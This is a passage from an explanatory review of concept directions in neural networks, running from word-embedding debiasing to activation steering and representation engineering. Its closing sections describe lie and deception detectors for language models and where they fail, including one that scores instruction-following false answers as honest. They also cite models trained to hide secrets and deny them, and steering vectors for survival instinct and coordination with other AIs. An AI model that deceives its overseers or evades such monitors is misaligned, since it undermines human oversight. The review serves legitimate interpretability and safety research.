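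The classifier was a support vector machine (SVM) with an RBF kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, so it could have reached 88.88% accuracy even if no other direction revealed the labels. The clustering result is more informative. K-means assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between two clusters is flat, and a linear classifier could have used the same boundary. Removing g therefore left most of the gender information linearly readable for those 1,000 words. They were the most extreme words in the vocabulary, though, and clustering would probably be less accurate for typical ones.

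Neutralising changes word vectors very little, because it removes only one dimension out of 300. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a cosine of 0.3 with g and a cosine of 0.5 with each other. Removing g lowers their similarity to (0.5 − 0.09)/(1 − 0.09) = 0.45, so they are still close to each other, and they also stay close to "caregiver" and "teacher". This explains why scores on the standard benchmarks barely changed and why the stereotyped words stayed together.

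Some of the similarity that remains after debiasing may not be gender bias. "Nurse" and "caregiver" would be similar even in a world without stereotypes, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had made the same point about "mathematician" and "geometry". Counting a word's neighbours can't separate shared meaning from shared gender. For some uses, though, the distinction doesn't matter. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a program that screens CVs and learns from past decisions to prefer men. It doesn't need access to "he" or "she" if words typical of men's CVs still cluster together. They conclude that the gender direction is a good way to measure a word's gender association but doesn't determine it. Their argument is convincing, and it means that a score of zero along g is not evidence that an embedding is neutral.

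### Removing many directions

If one direction isn't enough, the obvious reply is to remove more. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which finds the directions by training classifiers:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Project the classifier's direction out of every vector.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

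Each new classifier is trained only on vectors from which the earlier directions have been removed, so its direction is at right angles to all of them. This avoids the problem in Schmidt's code, where removing a second direction could restore part of the first.

"Null It Out" applied INLP to GloVe embeddings of the 150,000 most common words. Words were labeled by their position along the he − she direction, with 7,500 taken from each end as male-biased or female-biased and 7,500 from the middle as neutral. A linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly before INLP, but its accuracy fell to 49.3%, about chance, after 35 rounds. The k-means clusters also no longer matched gender.

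Removing more directions would not have been enough by itself. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed the ten differences between the hand-picked pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used, a linear classifier still reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP. Pairs such as she–he show how the embedding represents gender in words that are gendered by definition, but not everything that separates stereotypically female words from stereotypically male ones, which may include the difference between fashion and sport.

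INLP still left some gender information in the vectors. A small neural network trained on the projected vectors recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, although an SVM with an RBF kernel, the kind Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance. A property can therefore remain in the vectors even when one non-linear classifier fails to recover it. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the bias of its 100 nearest neighbours also fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

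Each round of projection also removes a dimension, and *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that enough rounds would reduce the vectors to zero. It proposes using the gradients of a non-linear classifier instead, which doesn't reduce the number of dimensions.

Choosing a better direction at the start also limits the damage. Suppose the average female-biased word is at (2, 1) and the average male-biased word is at (−2, −1). If the first classifier uses (1, 0), projecting it out leaves the averages at (0, 1) and (0, −1), so a second round is necessary. Projecting out the difference in means, (4, 2), moves both averages to (0, 0) in one round. On the same gender task, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that this single projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of random words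 less. A later theorem explains why equal averages protect against linear classifiers. INLP still did better on one standard test of bias, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether, for example, female names lie closer to family words and male names to career words.

### The choice of seed words

INLP takes its labels from he − she, and the mean projection also needs labelled words, so the choice of a few starting words, called seed words, still matters. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 widely cited papers and found that researchers often reused earlier sets or gave no reason for their choice. Some sets contained the bias they were meant to measure. One list for "domestic work" included "mom", and one for "ugliness" included "fat" and "wrinkled".

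They also tested the ten gender pairs from 2016. In vectors trained on *New York Times* articles, the original pairs gave one dominant component, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had reported. Shuffling the same twenty words into different pairs left no dominant component. The results were similarly unstable in the original Google News embedding.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let the first number stand for gender and the second for whether a word is a pronoun or a family term, with

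she = (1, 1), he = (−1, 1), daughter = (1, −1), son = (−1, −1)

The differences she − he and daughter − son are both (2, 0), so PCA finds the gender direction. If we instead pair "she" with "son" and "daughter" with "he", the differences are (2, 2) and (2, −2). The words in each pair now differ as much by being a pronoun or a family term as they do by gender, so PCA can't single out the gender direction. The difference in means is (2, 0) with either pairing, though it still depends on which words are in the list.

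The corpus affects the direction too. The *Times* articles came from April to June 2016, and the words at the male end of the direction included "baseball", "pitching" and "syndergaard", the surname of a New York pitcher. Antoniak and Mimno also compared how closely words for women were associated with unpleasant words in reviews of romance books and in reviews of history and biography books. The difference between the genres was large with some published lists of female words and absent with others, so a researcher who used only one list could not tell that the result depended on it.

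### Does it help in applications?

Debiasing an embedding is useful only if it makes the software built on it fairer. In 2020, researchers mostly assumed it would. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), using word2vec and fastText embeddings in English and Spanish. They compared embeddings with different amounts of bias according to WEAT, and measured the bias of two applications that used them. One application identified which person or thing a phrase refers to, and the other detected hate speech. They measured the hate speech detector's bias as the difference in its performance between tweets targeting men and tweets targeting women.

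According to the summary in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), the WEAT score did not correlate with the application's bias in most cases. One possible reason is that an application also learns from its own training data, which may contain stereotypes that the embedding lacks. The 2024 paper also describes a study of language models in which a different internal measure tracked application bias to some degree, so the lack of correlation may be partly due to WEAT itself. Even so, a lower bias score for an embedding is weak evidence that applications built on it will treat people more fairly.

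Removing gender inside the application has worked better. Ravfogel and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a person's profession from a short biography, using 393,423 biographies covering 28 professions. For each profession, they measured the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified women and men in that job. When the classifier used activations from BERT, an early transformer, INLP cut the typical gap from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. With fastText word vectors, the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.089 and accuracy from 78.1% to 73.0%.

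INLP roughly halved the gap and lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. This is much better evidence of a practical benefit than a list of analogies, because it measures what happens to the people in the data. But the researchers fitted INLP to biographies from the same dataset and retrained the final classifier afterwards, so the result doesn't show that someone could clean an embedding once and then use it safely anywhere. They also warn that the protection holds only when the next step is a linear classifier.

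### Gender directions in language models

A test of a gender direction is harder to pass in a language model, because every layer after the intervention is non-linear. Fabien, a researcher at the AI auditing organisation SaferAI, ran such a test on two older models, GPT-J and GPT-2. He took pairs of sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". At a chosen layer, he kept the activation from one sentence but replaced its component along the gender direction with the component from the other. If that direction carries all the gender information the model uses, the next-word probabilities should switch to match the other sentence.

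In GPT-J, the directions from trained probes mostly failed this test. They did almost as badly as the difference between the model's unembedding vectors for "she" and "he", which worked on simple examples at the last layer but not in the middle of the network. Two other methods did better: one looks for a direction whose removal stops linear classifiers from separating the two groups, and the other uses gradient descent to find the direction that makes the swap succeed. Both directions also worked to some extent on French sentences, although Fabien had used only English ones to find them. Probes did better in GPT-2. Fabien cautioned that his data were too limited to settle whether a single direction captures most of the concept.

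Fabien later added two less encouraging results. The direction trained on the swap worked much less well on ordinary web text in which a program had swapped names and pronouns, while removing the difference in means still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also did not consistently reduce the model's bias on standard benchmarks, even though a direction could control whether the model wrote "his" or "her". Zou and colleagues later tried to control bias in a chat model with representation engineering.

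## How did the method move from word embeddings into hidden layers?

Debiasing a word embedding means correcting one fixed vector per word, but an activation varies with the layer, the position and the context. The later layers may also amplify whatever a researcher adds to an activation, or make no use of it.

The effect of adding a vector to a hidden layer depends on the activation it is added to. For example, suppose a later layer turns a number x into x − 3 if x is above 3, and into 0 otherwise. Adding 2 to x leaves the output unchanged if x is 0, raises it from 0 to 1 if x is 2, and raises it from 2 to 4 if x is 5. Researchers therefore had to find out by experiment whether concept vectors would still work in hidden layers, and they started with images.

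### Image generators

An image generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried the king and queen arithmetic on one that draws faces. They took latent vectors that had produced men with glasses, men without glasses and women without glasses, and computed

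man with glasses − man without glasses + woman without glasses

The generator turned the result into an image of a woman with glasses. The arithmetic was unstable with one example of each kind, but averaging three of each made it consistent. Doing the same arithmetic on the pixels gave only a noisy overlap of faces.

They also made a "turn" vector from averaged examples of faces looking left and faces looking right. Adding multiples of it to the latent vectors of other faces turned those faces. This is steering in the modern sense, because the vector came from one set of examples and worked on others. However, they judged the pictures by eye and gave no success rate.

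These edits changed the latent vector, which is the generator's input, not a hidden layer. Radford and colleagues also made one edit inside a hidden layer. They drew 52 boxes around windows in generated pictures of bedrooms and trained a logistic regression to tell activations inside the boxes from activations elsewhere. Then they switched off the 200 feature maps (grids of activations, each computed by one filter) that the classifier weighted positively. The generator mostly stopped drawing windows and often put doors or mirrors in their place, though picture quality dropped somewhat.

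In *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) computed a difference in means on a much larger scale. Their model includes an encoder, which converts an existing photograph into a latent vector, so they could use a public set of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. They made one vector for each attribute. Adding the vector for a fringe gave a face a fringe that matched its hair colour and texture.

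These attribute vectors also captured correlated attributes. In the photographs, men are much more likely than women to have a moustache, and the vector for being male tended to add one. Larsen and colleagues warned that the method would have trouble with highly correlated attributes such as heavy makeup and lipstick, and a later smile vector had a similar problem.

### Concept activation vectors

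Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used hidden-layer directions to explain a network's decisions. For example, they tested whether an image classifier relies on stripes when it recognises a zebra. They collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, recorded the activations at one layer for both groups, and trained a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary. It consists of that classifier's weights, so correlated noise can pull it away from the concept.

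Next they measured how the network's score for "zebra" responds to a very small step along the vector. If h(a) is the score that the later layers compute from activation a, and v is the CAV with length 1, the sensitivity is

S = ∇h(a) · v

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score rises as each number in the activation increases. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and a photograph's gradient is (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more stripiness raises the zebra score. For another photograph, whose gradient is (1, −1), S = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the same change lowers the score. The gradients differ because the later layers aren't linear.

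The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. It measures how often the concept helps but not how much, because a sensitivity of 0.001 counts the same as one of 10. Even a set of random pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically retrained the classifier 500 times against different random pictures and discarded concepts whose average score didn't differ significantly from 0.5.

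To check the scores against a known answer, the researchers trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with captions of varying reliability. They then removed the captions, so only networks that had relied on the image should stay accurate. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. The networks always relied more on the image for cabs, while for cucumbers they relied on it more as the captions became less reliable. The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a decision. These people correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

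This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it concerns how the network uses the direction. But a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny step. In the earlier example, the gradient at x = 2 is zero, yet adding 2 changes the output. Kim and colleagues also didn't use their vectors to correct a network. They found that a model for grading diabetic eye disease gave too much weight to a type of aneurysm in mild cases, and a doctor said she would like to tell it to give that sign less weight. Doing so would have required adding or removing a vector while the model ran.

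### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, applied the method to a language model's hidden layers to make its answers more truthful. They first found that probes trained on LLaMA-7B's activations could tell true answers to TruthfulQA questions from false ones with up to 83.3% accuracy, about 40 points higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers. That gap overstates the probes' advantage, because a true-or-false classifier can get 50% by guessing, but it suggested that the activations contained information the model wasn't using.

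They looked for that information in the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. Each head writes its own small vector into the residual stream. Li and colleagues paired every question with true and false answers, recorded each head's output at the last token, and trained one probe per head. Many heads did no better than chance. They kept the 48 most accurate ones and, while the model wrote its answer, changed the output of each at every new token:

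new output = old output + ασθ

Here θ is the truthful direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is the strength of the shift. The chosen strength, α = 15, moves a head's output by 15 standard deviations, far beyond its normal range. Because the shift is the same for every input, it can also be built permanently into the model as a constant added at each layer.

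*Inference-Time Intervention* compared four kinds of direction for θ: the probe's weights, the difference in means, random directions, and directions from contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses paired true and false answers without their labels. The main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment".

| Direction | Truthful × informative | Truthful |
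| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Random | 31.2% | 32.3% |
| CCS | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 36.3% |
| Difference in means | 42.3% | 45.1% |

The random direction did almost nothing, so the improvement didn't come from merely disturbing the model. The difference in means raised the score by 11.8 points and the probe direction raised it by 4.3, even though the probe had been trained to separate true answers from false ones. Li and colleagues tuned the strength of each direction separately, so the gap isn't due to adding too little of the probe vector. This result was an early sign that the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for steering.

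The best-known result comes from Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, whose combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. For Vicuna, another such model, truthfulness rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose less, from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the combined score by truthfulness gives informativeness, which fell from about 93% to 84%. In LLaMA-7B, stronger steering also made the model answer "I have no comment" more often.

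When both methods could use only 5% of the questions, putting example answers in LLaMA-7B's prompt worked better than steering, at 49.5% versus 43.5%. Combining the two gave 51.4%. Without any adjustment, the vectors also improved accuracy on other tests, from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions that people had typed into Google and from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia.

### Activation addition

Inference-time intervention needs labelled answers, whereas activation addition needs only two prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues developed activation addition independently in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). Three of the researchers had worked on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), which partly controlled where a maze-solving agent went by combining activations from separate runs. They then tried the same approach with text.

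To make a love vector, researchers run the model on "Love" and on "Hate", padding the shorter prompt with spaces if the two have different numbers of tokens. At a chosen layer, they subtract the second run's activations from the first's, position by position, and multiply the resulting vectors by a strength c. Then they run the model on the user's prompt and add them to the activations at its first few positions. Attention carries the effect to later positions. GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult when unsteered, and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when the love vector was added.

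The most thorough test used a vector for "weddings" minus a blank space. At the best layer, over 90% of steered completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. Turner and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. The vector cut perplexity by 12.5% on sentences about weddings and left it almost unchanged on other sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence helped about as much on the wedding sentences but raised perplexity by 13% on the others. So adding the vector has a different effect from inserting the word, although a single bare word is a crude prompt for comparison.

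Another experiment tested whether hidden layers add anything to a word vector. The researchers subtracted GPT-2-XL's layer 20 activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger" and added the result at the same layer, which made the model's text abusive. They then added the difference between the two words' embeddings, before any layer had processed them, at layer 20. This had almost no effect. A difference taken just before layer 2 made some completions angrier and others friendly. Judging from sample completions, they concluded that a useful anger vector comes mostly from the layers' processing. That is plausible, but activations in early layers are also much smaller, so the embedding difference may have failed partly because it was too small.

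Many of the examples look impressive partly because the researchers tried different prompt pairs until they found ones that worked, and printed the best of three completions. They also published failures. Subtracting a blank space instead of "Hate" from "Love" left the model as hostile as before, and a wedding vector at strength 100 produced broken sentences.

The measured effects on broader properties were smaller. OPT, an open model from Meta, continued negative film reviews in a positive way 56% of the time with the vector and 45% without it, but a measure of disfluency more than doubled. A 2024 revision of the paper added results for LLaMA-3, whose success rate on film reviews rose more, from 42% to 67%. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, OPT's average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112. Zou and colleagues later compared activation addition with their own methods.

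### Contrastive activation addition

A vector from a single pair of prompts also includes any unrelated differences between them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, once ending in the answer that shows a behaviour and once in the answer that shows its opposite. One question is whether the model consents to being changed to use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The vector is the difference between the mean activations at the answer letter for the two sets of prompts.

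The two texts in a pair differ only in the answer letter, but the activation at that letter also reflects the question, so in the middle layers it can represent what choosing that answer means. In plots of activations from Llama 2 7B Chat, answers that refused a request and answers that complied separated quite suddenly at layer 10.

The answer letter can also affect the vector. Suppose "A" contributes +1 along some direction and "B" contributes −1. The difference for a pair is then +2 when A is the positive answer and −2 when B is. These differences cancel if each letter is positive equally often. If A is positive in 70% of pairs, the average is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, and the vector will also push the model towards answering "A".

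They steered the model by adding the vector at every position after the user's prompt. The table gives the average probability, over 50 new questions, that the 13B model assigned to the answer showing each behaviour. Corrigibility here means accepting correction or changes from developers, myopic reward means preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later, and sycophancy means agreeing with the user.

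| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

For six behaviours, adding and subtracting the vector each moved the score in the intended direction. For sycophancy, adding the vector slightly lowered the score. These results are averages, and later tests found that the effect of such vectors varies widely between inputs.

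In four of the seven cases, steering alone did better than a system prompt asking for the behaviour, and in the other three it did worse. Combining them often had a larger effect than either alone. For corrigibility, the prompt alone gave 0.79, the vector alone 0.83 and both 0.93.

Free-form writing is a harder test than multiple-choice questions, because the vectors came from data similar to multiple-choice answers. GPT-4 rated the 7B model's free-form answers. Adding the corrigibility vector raised the corrigibility score from 2.82 to 4.70, but adding the refusal vector left the refusal score at 4.62. Larger multiples of the vectors made the writing worse.

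Panickssery and colleagues also report that steering does little harm to general knowledge. They tested this on questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models, after reducing each question to two options. The probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Guessing gives 0.5, so the fall to 0.57, which occurred when they subtracted the hallucination vector, removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

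Steering worked best at about the same layer for every behaviour, layer 13 in the 7B model and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. A vector computed at layer 13 also worked when applied at other layers, and it worked better at some earlier ones. Its effect dropped sharply when it was applied from around layer 17 onwards, perhaps because the model had already used the information to determine its answer.

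## How does representation engineering read a concept inside a model?

Earlier researchers who worked on hidden layers mostly tried to change one behaviour at a time. Zou and colleagues proposed a general programme with two parts, reading and control. Reading finds a vector for a concept and uses it to score activations, and control uses such vectors to change what the model does. They applied the same reading procedure to truth, utility, morality, power, risk and emotion, mostly in Meta's LLaMA-2 models.

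### Top-down and bottom-up

Zou and colleagues presented representation engineering as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network through its circuits. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out a particular computation. For example, they cite a circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

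Zou and colleagues draw their argument from neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view explains thought through connections between individual neurons, while the Hopfieldian view explains it through patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They think the Hopfieldian view has explained complex thought better, and they want a counterpart for AI that starts from whole activations and works down. Someone could in principle derive human psychology from neurotransmitters, but that wouldn't be a useful way to study psychology. Finding circuits also takes a lot of manual work.

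Bartoszcze and colleagues add that a network may store more concepts than it has neurons. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated things, and a direction across all the neurons can be easier to interpret. This is a good argument against studying neurons one at a time, but not against studying circuits, which can also connect directions.

Zou and colleagues go further and say circuits are unlikely to fully explain a network even in principle, because some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers. This argument is weaker because a circuit can have backup parts.

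The argument for circuits is that they show how a model arrives at its output. A vector can separate true answers from false ones without showing what produced the separation or, as with any probe, whether the model uses it. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) points out that a probe's failure to find a feature doesn't prove that the model ignores it either.

The mechanism behind a model's behaviour can matter for safety. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded bias against certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe those applicants more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording. A high score on a deception vector would not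 show which of these happened.

Zou and colleagues accept that both kinds of research are worth doing. Theirs is much cheaper, but it leaves the mechanism unexplained.

### Linear artificial tomography

Zou and colleagues call their reading method linear artificial tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scans. It has three steps.

**Design a stimulus and a task.** To find a concept, the researcher puts many different texts into one template:

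> Consider the amount of CONCEPT in the following: STIMULUS. The amount of CONCEPT is

For utility, the concept word is "happiness" and each stimulus is a short scenario. The scenarios need no labels, as long as some are happier than others. Accuracy fell sharply when Zou and colleagues gave the model the scenarios without the template that asks about happiness.

**Collect activations.** LAT examines the model's activations instead of its reply. The template stops just before the answer would begin, and LAT normally uses the activation at this last token. The model is about to predict a word for the amount of happiness, so the activation there should contain whatever the model has computed about that amount.

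Zou and colleagues fit a linear model to the activations. They usually take the difference between paired activations, rescale each difference to length 1 and apply PCA. They call the first principal component the reading vector. Using 50 pairs of examples for each concept, they found vectors that identified the more probable of two events 92.6% of the time and the riskier of two 90.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

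### Concepts and functions

A model can detect a lie in a story without lying itself. Zou and colleagues therefore distinguish concepts, such as truth and utility, from processes the model carries out, such as lying and power-seeking, which they call functions. To find a function, they keep the text the same and change the instruction before it.

| | Concept | Function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | Truth, utility, risk | Lying, power-seeking |
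| What differs within a pair | The text | The instruction |
| Where LAT takes activations | The last token of the question | Every token of the response |

For honesty, one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest one. For power-seeking, the two characters are "ambitious, power-seeking" and "docile, power-aversive". The same response follows both prompts. A model has to keep acting honestly or dishonestly for as long as it writes, so each token of the response can give a pair of activations, and a ten-token response can give ten pairs. The method needs a model that follows instructions, so Zou and colleagues used chat models for functions such as these.

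They found that concept vectors for morality and power could track how the model judged a scenario, but function vectors were better at tracking whether the model itself was inclined to act immorally or seek power.

### Reading truthfulness

On five ordinary question-answering tests, LAT was more accurate than prompting LLaMA-2 with the same number of examples. The average advantage ranged from 0.8 to 10.8 percentage points. It was larger on TruthfulQA, where Zou and colleagues compared three ways of choosing an answer.

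Standard scoring picks the answer whose text has the highest probability. The verbal rating comes from asking the model how truthful each answer is. Seven possible replies are worth from −1 to 1 in equal steps, and the answer's score is the average of these values, weighted by the probability the model gives each reply. If the model gives 60% to a reply worth 1/3 and 40% to the reply worth 1, the answer scores 0.6. LAT puts the answer into its template and scores it by the model's activation along a truthfulness vector.

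They computed that vector from three sets of examples: 50 school science questions from the ARC benchmark, five question-and-answer pairs that the 13B model had written, and six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA, each with a true and a false answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 13B | 70B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard scoring | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
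| Verbal rating | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 | 47.2 |
| LAT, ARC questions | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 | 56.8 |
| LAT, model-written examples | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 | 60.6 |
| LAT, sample questions | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 | 60.7 |

The 70B model's score rose from 29.9% to 69.8% without any change to its weights. Zou and colleagues used labeled examples to choose each vector's sign and layer. These were 25 more ARC questions for the first set, five more model-written examples for the second, and the same six sample questions for the third.

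Reading did not always beat the verbal rating. On the ARC questions, reading was slightly less accurate on average for the 13B model, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across 15 runs.

### Does the gap mean that the model is lying?

Zou and colleagues define a truthful model as one that avoids false statements and an honest model as one that says what it believes. They conclude that the 70B model's standard scores are low largely because it "knowingly" gives answers that differ from its internal concept of truth, which they consider dishonest.

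The 70B model's verbal ratings are evidence against the idea that it was hiding the truth. LAT gained 39.9 points over standard scoring, but asking the model to rate each answer gained 29.3, nearly three-quarters as much, without reading any activations. A model that was hiding the truth would be unlikely to reveal it when simply asked.

A better explanation is that standard scoring measures how probable a piece of text is. People often repeat misconceptions, so a model trained on their writing should assign misconceptions high probability. Length also affects the score, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a false answer has four tokens with probability 0.5 each, and a true one has ten tokens with probability 0.7 each. The false answer scores higher (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.063 against 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028), although each token in the true answer is more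 probable.

Liu and colleagues examined such gaps in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They trained probes to recognise correct answers and compared the probes' results with the models' outputs on three sets of questions. For the question "Is Sting a police officer?", one model's output was yes, while the probe's result was no. They counted a disagreement as possible deception only if the probe was right and the output wrong, both with high confidence.

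Such cases were rare on two of the three sets. More often, the probe or the output was uncertain, or each did better on different questions. On science questions, GPT-J's outputs were 84.1% accurate and its probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%. So the output contained correct information that the probe had missed, which wouldn't happen if the model were only hiding what the probe could read. These models were small and had no chat training, so lying may be more common in newer ones.

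Even a confident disagreement wouldn't prove that the model is lying. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. It may be acting on a learned reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model that plays a deceptive character may be following an instruction, and some prompts appear to change what the model believes. Repeating a common misconception on TruthfulQA seems closer to the reflex than to a lie.

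The TruthfulQA result is good evidence that the activations contain information about truth that standard scoring misses. It is weak evidence of dishonesty.

### Is there a single truth direction?

Zou and colleagues also argue that the model has a consistent concept of truth, because vectors from three different sources gave similar accuracy. Similar accuracy doesn't establish this, since two vectors can score equally well on one test and make different errors on another.

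In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false statement outranks every true one.

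By layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. They may have detected whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement, so a truth direction can generalize to negated statements.

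The truth of arithmetic equations became linearly readable only in later layers, and probes transferred less well to tasks that needed several steps. According to Poulis and colleagues, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had found a similar limit, with truth directions transferring well to simple logical changes but less well to harder question-answering tests.

Choosing a layer with a labelled validation set can therefore yield one that works for simple facts but fails elsewhere. However, one result from Poulis and colleagues supports the LAT template. They found that instructing the model to judge whether a statement is correct can help probes transfer between factual tasks.

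### The honesty detector

To detect lying itself, Zou and colleagues extracted a vector for honesty as a function. They placed true statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the resulting vector distinguished held-out examples of the two conditions with over 90% accuracy.

This result shows less than it seems to, because a vector that only detected which instruction the model had received would also pass the test. The statements were true in both conditions, so the test contained no completed lies.

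The next test used scenarios without such instructions. For each token, the detector added up the dishonesty scores from the middle 20 layers. In one scenario, the user asked the model what it would tell a teacher after copying a friend's homework, and the model admitted the copying. In another, the user told the model that it had killed someone and didn't want to get caught, and the model claimed self-defence. The second response showed much more activity along the dishonesty direction. But the scenarios also differed in topic, and the mention of a killing could affect the activations whether or not the model lied.

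In a longer example with a fixed topic, the model played a student whose D− the teacher could no longer check. At first it said it would report the D−, although it gave a C nearly the same probability (37.3%, against 39.8% for the D−). When the user added that the student had to avoid a bad grade, the model claimed a B+ and the dishonesty score rose. The detector also responded to the words "say that I did better" in a sentence where the model explained why it would not lie.

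Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that the detector also responds to thinking about lying. That may be true, but a useful monitor has to distinguish considering a lie from telling one. They left a full evaluation to later work.

### Later tests of lie detectors

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested the same kind of honesty vector on Llama 3.3 70B. They asked the model questions such as whether the Moon landing was staged, once as a normal assistant and once as a character who would get the answer wrong, such as a conspiracy theorist. They counted the character's false answers as lies because they contradicted what the model normally said. That is a debatable definition of lying, but it gives a clear test of whether a detector tracks truth.

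| Test of the honesty vector | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| True answers from the assistant, false ones from the character | 0.921 |
| Both answers placed after the character's prompt | 0.824 |
| Earlier examples make the false answer more probable | 0.588 |
| The character privately holds a false belief | 1.000 |
| The false answer follows a formatting instruction and the true one breaks it | 0.069 |

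In the last test, a prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer was 13 in round brackets, and the false one was 11 in square brackets. The honesty vector nearly always gave a higher score to the false answer, which followed the formatting instruction.

The training examples may partly explain this. A true statement obeys an instruction to be honest and disobeys an instruction to be dishonest, so a vector for obedience could separate the two groups as well as a vector for honesty. But the method leaves out each statement's last five tokens, and the tokens before them may not be enough to show whether the statement is true. Most of the other detectors, including some with very different training data, also scored far below chance.

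von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe with extra examples in which the correct answer breaks the instruction. It scored at least 0.976 on every test in the table. They had designed the examples to remove these particular problems, so high scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, but the improvement on the character test is more impressive.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) used nearly the same honest and deceptive prompts with Gemma 2 9B and reaches a more favourable conclusion, that its probes detect intent rather than particular content. However, when an instruction supplies the intent, it is hard to tell whether a probe detects that intent or the model's obedience to the instruction.

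Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lies that came from training by fine-tuning 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version assumed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. Its written reasoning mentioned the secret, which is reasonable evidence that the denial was a lie.

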